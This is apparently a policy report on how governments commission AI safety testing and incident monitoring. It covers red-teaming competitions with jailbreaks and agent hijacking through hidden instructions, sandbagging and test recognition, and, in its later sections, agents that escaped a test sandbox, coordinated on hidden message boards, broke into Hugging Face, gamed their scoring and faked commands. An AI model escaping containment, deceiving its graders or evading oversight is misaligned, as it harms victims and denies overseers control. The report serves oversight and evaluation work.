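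AI that helps novices with computer-based biology tasks does not necessarily help them complete laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those using the internet. Neither study has a known link to a government contract.

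Those percentages represent only about four or five people in each group, so the laboratory result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. In Hong's later analysis of the individual tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). An official could reasonably rule out a tenfold increase in success with mid-2025 models, but not a doubling.

#### Conditions to put in the contract

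Even a large study can go wrong if people in the control group secretly use AI, or if the developer updates the model halfway through. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 27 points under the assumptions used above.

One interviewee, who was preparing a cyber study, noticed that a public model refused more requests after an unannounced update. If the study had already started, early and late participants would have received different amounts of help. A contract can require a fixed version of the model for the whole study, but the contractor needs the developer's cooperation to provide that version.

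The contractor can apply other remedies itself. It can give the control group laptops that block AI websites, monitor how the laptops are used, and offer an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating. It can also test everyone's skill with AI before assigning them to groups, because a complete beginner may get little from even a very capable model. Contractors can seldom recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals. The final report should explain how these people differ from the attackers in the risk model.

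#### Studies of wider effects

AISI has already published several studies of the kind it hired Prolific to support. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the 33% figure is about two percentage points either way.

UK AISI also ran experiments in which people talked about political issues with AI models and reported their views before and after. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than increasing its size. In a separate experiment, AI and internet search had almost identical effects on people's political knowledge. AISI does not say which contractor, if any, recruited the participants.

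Officials should keep the results of the persuasion experiments separate from those of the comparison with internet search. The experiments measure whether a model can change opinions in a conversation designed for persuasion, but the same model may have no such effect when a voter asks it an ordinary question. The comparison with internet search is closer to measuring the model's effect in everyday use.

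### Attacks on safeguards

The most useful deliverable from red-teaming is a full record of the testers' requests, the methods they tried, how long each took and the model's outputs. The developer can use this record to fix the weaknesses the testers found, and AISI can later use it to check whether the fixes work.

Some contracts fund preparation for such tests rather than the tests themselves. DSIT paid Faculty £298,630 to improve AISI's threat models and its taxonomies of safeguards and attacks. With a good taxonomy, testers can see which combinations of attack and safeguard they have not tried. If it lists 8 kinds of attack and 5 kinds of safeguard, there are 40 combinations to consider.

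AISI compared two models released six months apart by measuring how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the older model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one, which required an original attack. The comparison shows a real improvement, but the time depends on the tester's skill and luck, and another expert might have broken the newer model's safeguards in two hours. The result also applies only to biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most other subjects.

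A jailbroken model may comply with a request but give a wrong answer, or one that a novice couldn't follow, so a successful jailbreak doesn't prove serious danger. AISI therefore needs to measure both how long it takes to break the safeguards and the model's knowledge.

Competitions bring in many more attackers. Gray Swan (2025), a company that organises them, ran one with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave while acting as agents, and 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The $171,800 in prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the competition. AISI used attacks from this competition to show that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks.

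CAISI and AISI also worked with Gray Swan on a study of another competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, websites and other material. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common. A public body with a limited budget could therefore collect attacks on the most resistant model first and try them on the rest. CAISI describes this work as a research collaboration, and neither competition has a known contract notice.

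The 3.4% success rate is a poor measure of how safe the models were, because participants could repeat what worked and concentrate on easy targets. One attack that works every time may be more dangerous than a thousand that each worked once. The data CAISI will receive on the attackers' strategies is more useful than the total number of successes.

### Software that runs the tests

Testing an agent requires an environment where it can act, as well as the text connection that is enough for testing a chatbot. Software such as Inspect gives the model a task, passes its commands to an isolated computer, returns the results and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A grader then checks the outcome. The Commission is buying a common interface for these evaluations in its agent-testing lot.

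The contractor should deliver the code, instructions for running it and a set of trial tasks with known results. If another team runs the same model on the trial tasks and gets 40% where the contractor got 70%, something is wrong with the set-up, and officials should find the cause before they test a new model.

The sealed-off computer must keep the agent from reaching real systems. UK AISI released a toolkit for this in August 2025 as part of its work on autonomous systems. Inspect's standard set-up uses containers, which need relatively little computing power but share much of the underlying computer. Ghanem explained that AISI chose full virtual machines for its cyber ranges so that it could include Windows computers, realistic firewalls and monitoring tools. Virtual machines reproduce a company's network more faithfully, but take more work to build and more computing power to run.

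### How much testing is enough

The trade-off between realism and cost applies to every test here. In the EU it is also a legal matter, because any test that the Commission requires from a developer must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether a test is proportionate. They include staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but they wrote in a personal capacity, according to Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026).

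EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test gives enough information about a particular risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the test is realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to show changes in ability. A realistic test that every model passes is not sensitive enough.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, time, computing power and intrusion, such as demanding access to a model's internal workings. If a €10,000 test answers a question as well as a €50,000 test, the Commission should not require the more expensive one.

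Once the wasteful tests are removed, the rest range from cheap and rough to expensive and informative. The balancing step is to choose among them based on how dangerous the model seems, how sure the evaluators are and how large the developer is. A €500,000 test may be reasonable for a company about to release a model to millions of people, but not for a small firm whose model shows no signs of danger.

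Mougan and colleagues compare three sets of cyber tests in which models look for flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, partly because it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to cost the most.

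The researchers suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Suppose a cheap test costs €5,000 per model and a full one €100,000. Giving the full test to 20 models would cost €2 million. If all 20 take the cheap test first and only six then need the full one, the total falls to €700,000.

The savings depend on the cheap test missing very few dangerous models. If 2 of the 20 models are dangerous and the test has a 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 19% chance that it misses at least one. If careless testing raises the chance of missing each one to 40%, the chance of missing at least one rises to 64%. Mougan and colleagues do not give a formula for weighing information against cost, and conclude that people must use their judgment to make the final choice. One of them, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote the HonestCyberEval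 paper, so a comparison by someone with no stake in any of the three would be useful.

### Low scores from weak elicitation

Careless evaluators often stop a test too soon. Evaluators limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model may process in each attempt. UK AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than usual. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

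Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the tester's choice of limit would determine whether the model crossed it.

Public bodies can afford higher token limits. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would therefore cost around $10,000 per model, much less than the contract for building the tasks. But the evidence comes from cyber tests, and higher limits may not improve results as much on some software tasks.

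A model's score also depends on its tools and instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up needed 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate.

A contract can require the contractor to report every limit it set and to plot the success rate as the limit rises. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The contractor can also set aside separate tasks for improving the tools, so that it does not tailor them to the tasks used for scoring. AISI sometimes deliberately uses a low limit to compare models over time, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes the result as a measure of a model's full ability.

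### Tests that leak into training data

Elicitation problems make a model look weaker than it is, and leaked tests make it look stronger. People who solve public hacking exercises often publish their solutions, and a model may learn these in training. But hundreds of people have tried the public exercises, so AISI gets human results for free, whereas it has to pay for human results on private tasks.

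AISI's specification for cyber ranges forbids suppliers from trying out the tasks on any model with logging. Providers of commercial models may keep the text they are sent, and a later model trained on that text could reproduce the answers. A provider could also find out what the government is testing and improve its model on those tasks alone.

The rule affects everyday work, because a programmer who pastes a broken task into a commercial coding assistant may disclose it to the company that runs the assistant. The supplier can instead use an AI model that runs entirely on its own computers, or rely on its human testers and the worked solutions. AISI eventually has to give the tasks to the models it wants to test, so it needs their developers to agree not to keep the tasks or train on them.

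A contract can also require spare tasks that nobody uses at first. Suppose a model scores 75% on 100 tasks that AISI has used for a year and 50% on 100 spare ones of the same difficulty. The 25-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, so the older tasks have probably leaked. The spare tasks need human results too, so that AISI can check whether they are simply harder.

### Models that recognise a test

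A model can notice that it is being tested even if the test has been kept secret. For example, a simulated company with three employees and no old emails doesn't look much like a real one. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging).

AISI confirmed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of models doing so unprompted. The monitor found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models recognized that they were being tested and acted differently. These results come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

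Finding no cases among 2,700 suggests a true rate below about 1 in 900, but only if the monitor would have caught every case. If it catches half of them, the limit rises to about 1 in 450. The monitor could miss far more, because a model may hide its reasons or not write them down. AISI also tried methods that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but became less accurate when a larger model carried out a complex task with outside tools.

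A contractor can make simulated environments more convincing by adding routine files, irrelevant messages and ordinary mistakes. It can also run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the results. If a model refuses to leak a file in 95% of the obvious tests but only 70% of the less obvious ones, the second figure is the better guide to how the model will behave in use.

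The contract should require the complete records of every run, including any reasoning the developer makes available. AISI could then search them again when it has a better monitor, without paying for new tests.

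## Monitoring incidents and new risks

Besides testing models, a public body needs to know what goes wrong when companies and criminals use them, and what goes wrong inside the developer before release. It can monitor public sources, pay experts to review the research every year or so, and require developers to report serious incidents.

| | Incident reports | Watch on public sources | Research review |
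|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Developers' internal records, complaints from users | News, research papers, incident databases | Published studies, experts' judgement |
| Checking and sorting | Officials look for gaps, ask for documents and rank cases by severity | Analysts or software classify events and merge duplicates | Writers weigh conflicting studies and other experts comment on drafts |
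| What comes out | A file on one case | Alerts and a running list | A long report |
| Speed | Days | Hours to days | Months |
| Main weakness | The developer has to notice the incident and decide to report it | Incidents that nobody publishes stay hidden | New dangers can appear after the writers finish |

### What developers must report in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, the reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

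The Act doesn't say how many days count as undue delay. The Code of Practice does, for developers that sign it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set different deadlines for different kinds of harm:

| What the model was involved in | First report due after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
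| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that a model disrupted critical infrastructure is enough to start the two-day reporting period.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after their first report developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a developer discovers a cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolves it on 10 May, its first report is due by 6 March and its final report by 9 July. Officials may wait more than four months for a full explanation of the cause.

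The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in the events and the root cause. Besides checking their own logs, signatories have to watch the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report problems.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing and compares the arrangement to the EU's rules on reporting data breaches. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. Developers will have more reason to withhold information if the first reports lead straight to fines.

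### Watching the news

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor that quickly groups news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

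The classification was less reliable. The software labelled the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is doubtful for a platform of this kind. A week later a second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), identified the AI system as ChatGPT, although the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It also counted four other platforms as breached, whereas OpenAI (2026) had reported a milder incident in which the agents got into four accounts on four services, and only read data in two of them.

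These mistakes would matter to an official who used the list to decide which cases to pursue. A person therefore has to check that the event happened, identify the model, separate actual harm from near misses and decide who needs to know.

The briefings in the European Commission's six-lot tender should help the AI Office work out what an event means for its risk models and tests, because the Office gets little from a briefing that only repeats the week's news. The Commission describes the briefings as a complement to the Office's own monitoring. After the Hugging Face case, for example, the loss-of-control contractor could propose a test of whether agents in separate environments find a way to communicate, and the cyber contractor could estimate how soon criminals will have a model with the same capabilities.

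### RAND Europe and critical infrastructure

AISI can't require developers to report incidents, so it depends more on other ways of detecting problems. Its contract with RAND Europe ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026 and cost £348,959. That would pay for about five researchers for six months, at the €150,000 a year per researcher assumed earlier for the Commission's contractors.

In its award notice, DSIT (2026) asks for methods of monitoring risks from AI in critical infrastructure but does not list the individual deliverables. A usable method would have to specify what to measure, where to get the data and which results should prompt action.

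Suppose that in January, four of 20 water companies let an AI agent adjust their pumps. By December, twelve do, and nine of those use the same model. Nothing has gone wrong, so there is no incident to report, but a fault in that model could now affect nine companies at once. A regulator that saw the trend could ask all nine to show that their staff can still run the pumps by hand.

These figures are hard to collect because a water company may not know which model is inside the software it buys. This is also a problem for the Code's two-day deadline, because a developer can't report that its model disrupted a waterworks if neither it nor the operator knows the model was in the software. Regulators are better placed than AISI to ask for the figures, since they already collect information from the companies they supervise.

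The method is useful only if someone keeps applying it, but the contract ended after six months. Some of the results may also have to stay private, because a list of water companies that depend on one model would help an attacker.

### Mila and the International AI Safety Report

DSIT agreed to pay Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, £720,000 to supply the people to produce the second International AI Safety Report, a research review. They included technical specialists to write it, as well as graphic designers, proofreaders and a copy editor. AISI provided the secretariat.

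Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, chaired the report. According to DSIT, he was responsible for setting its scope, choosing the writers and senior advisers, managing the drafting and reviewing the result. He also convened the expert panel that advises on the report.

DSIT awarded the contract directly to Mila, arguing that only Mila could do the work for technical reasons and that the work repeated earlier services. Mila had already helped to deliver an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. DSIT also argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, whom ministers had appointed, and that no other organisation could arrange this.

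Ministers in effect chose the contractor when they chose the chair. The argument is convincing for the scientists, because a chair needs to be able to select and direct them. It is much weaker for design and proofreading, which many companies could do, but a separate competition for that work would have saved little. If it made up a tenth of the price and competition cut its cost by a fifth, the saving would be £14,400, before subtracting the cost of officials' time.

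DSIT published its intention to award the contract on 23 April 2025 and the award notice on 19 May. The 26-day gap left rivals time to object, compared with a gap of 31 minutes for the Centre for AI Measurement.

Bengio's team published two short updates in October and November 2025 and the full report in February 2026, before the contract's expected end on 31 March. A yearly review is more useful for questions on which studies conflict than for tracking incidents, since it can't cover a break-in that happens five months after publication. On whether AI helps novices with biology, for example, computer-based tests and laboratory trials have suggested different answers.

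### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 case tested all these arrangements. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to the test.

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below. Those for Hugging Face's side come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

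| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff trace a security alert to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders discover that someone or something has taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. Testing resumes two days later |
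| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, which began on 11 July, and announces that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' behaviour |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

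The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public warning. It had also gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anyone monitoring public sources could have learned on 16 July that an AI agent had carried out a serious attack, but not whose agent it was.

The AI Office probably found out a few days later. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had informed the Commission before the public knew. If this is right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of making the connection, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

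But the result depends on which day the count starts. By 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that an internal service had been under unauthorised control, though OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how important the agents' messages were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule that counts from the day a company "becomes aware" needs to specify whether an engineer's knowledge is enough.

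#### What only insiders could find out

OpenAI let two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face could study the traces on its own computers, but it had no way to count the agents or read their reasoning.

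The investigators' inside access also changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI first said the models were determined to get the test's solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring software. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating. A developer that believed the first explanation might only hide the answers better, leaving the impossible tasks and the weak scoring in place.

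OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes only from OpenAI. They had to use AI, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run, but only in small trials.

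METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered the break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that this exemption probably puts the case outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

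The exemption does not cover real-world testing. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company. OpenAI's use of two models adds a further complication, because it never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, but it does sell the other, GPT-5.6. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be odd if the duty to report an attack of this size depended on that 5%.

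OpenAI reported the case. The AI Office then requested information from both OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

### Incidents that go unreported

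The AI Office learned of other incidents less directly. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

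Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages for two months on an abandoned German wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything. It adds that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not give the date. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The Commission could resolve the conflict between these accounts by publishing a dated list of the reports it receives.

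Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies to it. The laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, have a similar gap. They share a definition of a reportable incident that has four categories. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

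In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had deceived the company. Even after six days of inside access, the evidence was mixed. The agents had tried to disguise their cheating from the scoring software, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Arnold and Llerena object that under laws requiring companies to report such deception, a company must know whether it happened before it has to file the report that would help others find out.

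Under one proposal, developers would have to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when no harm results, including those involving unreleased models. They could send a short notice first and the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, with companies' names removed if necessary. Governments would also share what they learn with one another.

The obvious drawback of a wider reporting duty is that it would bring in many minor reports. If five developers each filed 200 reports a year and each report took an official a day to assess, the work would occupy between four and five people full-time, more than a tenth of the AI Office's safety unit. If each report took an hour, one person could assess them all. Short forms and a quick first sort would therefore make a wider duty much more practical.

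A public body can also estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, outside researchers find nine, and six appear on both lists. Developers have reported six of the researchers' nine, or two thirds. If they report two thirds of all incidents, the total is 12 ÷ ⅔, or 18. The two lists together contain 15, so three incidents are on neither list.

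This method assumes that the lists are independent. They often won't be, because a researcher's discovery can prompt a developer to file a report. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Double counting and the missing denominator

The estimate also goes wrong if analysts fail to recognise the same incident on both lists. If they match only four of the six shared incidents, the estimated total rises from 18 to 27. Such mistakes are easy to make. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the Hugging Face case, so someone who counted entries would count that one incident at least three times. News of a pause in OpenAI's work prompted the last of these entries, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

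Sometimes it isn't clear how many incidents to count. The agents' message boards, the takeover of OpenAI's internal service and the attack on Hugging Face could be three incidents or one long one. The AI Office could give each case a reference number, with separate entries below it for each organisation affected, and ask developers and public databases to use the same number.

Even a perfect count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much people and companies used the models. Suppose there are 10 incidents in one year, when agents work for 50 million hours, and 20 the next, when they work for 200 million. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 per million hours. A regulator needs both figures to track how much the public is affected and whether agents are becoming safer per hour. Better detection can also raise the number of reported incidents. If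 developers caught a quarter of incidents in the first year and half in the second, reports would double even if nothing else changed.

The Hugging Face case shows how hard it is to choose a denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that round of tests. If there were 50,000, the 700 attackers made up 1.4%. But the attackers did not decide independently, since they recruited and helped one another through the message board. Another round of 50,000 agents might produce no attackers, or several thousand. For behaviour that spreads like this, the number of test rounds may be a better denominator than the number of agents.

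Developers hold the usage figures, and outsiders can't reconstruct them. In its requests for information, the AI Office could ask each developer for the hours of agent activity per quarter, split between customers' use and the developer's own, and the share of that activity the developer monitors. Figures on customers' use alone would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were working inside OpenAI.

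## Access to models and the independence of those who test them

Developers hold much more than usage figures, including records of their models' reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face until the company let three investigators into its offices. A public body that wants to check what a developer says happened needs people who can get this kind of access and have no stake in what they find.

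### Four roles

In the EU, people who test models can have four roles. A contractor, such as FAR.AI, works for the AI Office under a service contract. An independent expert evaluates a particular model for the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act. A member of the scientific panel, a group of 60 specialists, advises the AI Office and can help warn it about a dangerous model. An external evaluator tests a model for its developer, as the Code of Practice usually requires.

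| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The Commission, after a tender | The Commission | Public models, and others if the developer agrees | Risk models, tests and advice for the AI Office |
| Independent expert | The Commission | Not specified, presumably the Commission | Whatever the Commission orders, up to what the developer's employees have | Evidence on compliance or systemic risk |
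| Panel member | The Commission | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | No automatic access to models, some access to documents | Advice and formal alerts |
| External evaluator | The developer | Usually the developer | What the developer provides under the Code | The developer's own risk assessment |

Suppose a contractor, an independent expert, a panel member and an external evaluator each learn that a new model can guide a novice through making a toxin. The contractor tells the AI Office, which can then demand documents or begin an evaluation. The independent expert's result can be used directly in a case against the developer. The panel member has to persuade a majority of the panel to issue an alert. The external evaluator tells the developer, which has to consider the result before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

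### How the Commission gets access

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to a summary published with the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

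The Commission must specify the technical means, tools and components that the developer has to provide, and may set a minimum connection speed. Speed matters in long tests. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt that AISI used for cyber tests, could use 50 billion tokens. Processing them would take almost four months at 5,000 tokens a second, but less than six days at 100,000.

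The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. For a hacking test, evaluators may need only an API, the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. To find out whether a model hides its intentions, they might need to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The regulation allows for this, and also covers access to source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the work.

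The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging where necessary to keep test questions secret, while AISI needs the developer's agreement. Without logs, however, the developer has less evidence to dispute a result or show that an evaluator misused the model.

### Choosing an independent expert

The Commission can choose an independent expert in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a list of suitable applicants. It can appoint a member of the scientific panel directly. Or it can hold a procurement procedure under Article 167 of the EU's Financial Regulation.

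An ordinary service contract therefore doesn't entitle a firm to test a model under Article 92. The Commission must also appoint the firm as an independent expert. Because procurement is one of the three routes, the Commission could probably arrange the contract and the appointment through a single competition designed for both.

It is less clear whether the Commission could rely on the six-lot tender to appoint, say, SecureBio. The regulation's wording doesn't plainly rule this out. But bids closed almost eleven months before the Commission adopted the regulation, and the notice asked for technical assistance. A new call would be safer, because a developer could object that the bidders had competed for different work.

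The AI Office can have its own staff run a contractor's tests, so that the contractor doesn't need access to the model. The contractor writes the tasks and instructions, and officials run them using the access that the Commission has ordered. This works well unless the software has a fault. If a fault makes a model fail half the tasks, for example, the contractor may need to see confidential records to find it, and officials will first have to remove the developer's secrets from those records.

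Whichever route it chooses, the Commission must check that the expert is independent. Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires independence from any developer of AI systems or general-purpose models, including those the Commission is not investigating. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract, looking back at least 12 months. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The regulation gives no reason for this, but an expert who depends on repeat appointments may be reluctant to disappoint the officials who make them.

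None of these factors automatically rules anyone out. An academic who gave one paid talk at a developer ten months ago is a very different case from a company that earns half its income from a developer. The regulation sets no limit on income from developers, so the first few appointments will strongly influence the standard.

Experts must also keep business secrets and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. They can use their own security arrangements or have access to someone else's, so a professor without a secure laboratory could still qualify by working in another organisation's.

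A developer can object in writing to the choice of expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This high standard makes it harder for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging the expert. The Commission may also end an appointment if the expert's security measures fail or a change in circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt.

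### From a test result to a fine

An expert's findings can support a fine, so the developer has a right to answer them. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do so if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the rules and there is a risk of serious damage.

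The developer's right to see the evidence makes it harder to keep tests private. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, although they are not allowed to pass them on. The Commission doesn't have to disclose its internal documents, but it may have to disclose a test that proves the breach. This gives contractors another reason to prepare spare tasks.

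### The scientific panel

The Commission accepted applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Enforcement began two months later. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires at least four fifths of the scientific panel's members to be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's published list includes 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped write the Code of Practice that the AI Office now uses in enforcement. Most members work at universities.

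Panel members have no automatic access to models. For a particular task, the Commission can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two as contributors. If the rapporteur needs a developer's documents, at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission then obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors can read them, for a limited time.

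An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take action or close the alert. One possible action is an evaluation under Article 92, so the panel can prompt the Commission to use its strongest testing powers.

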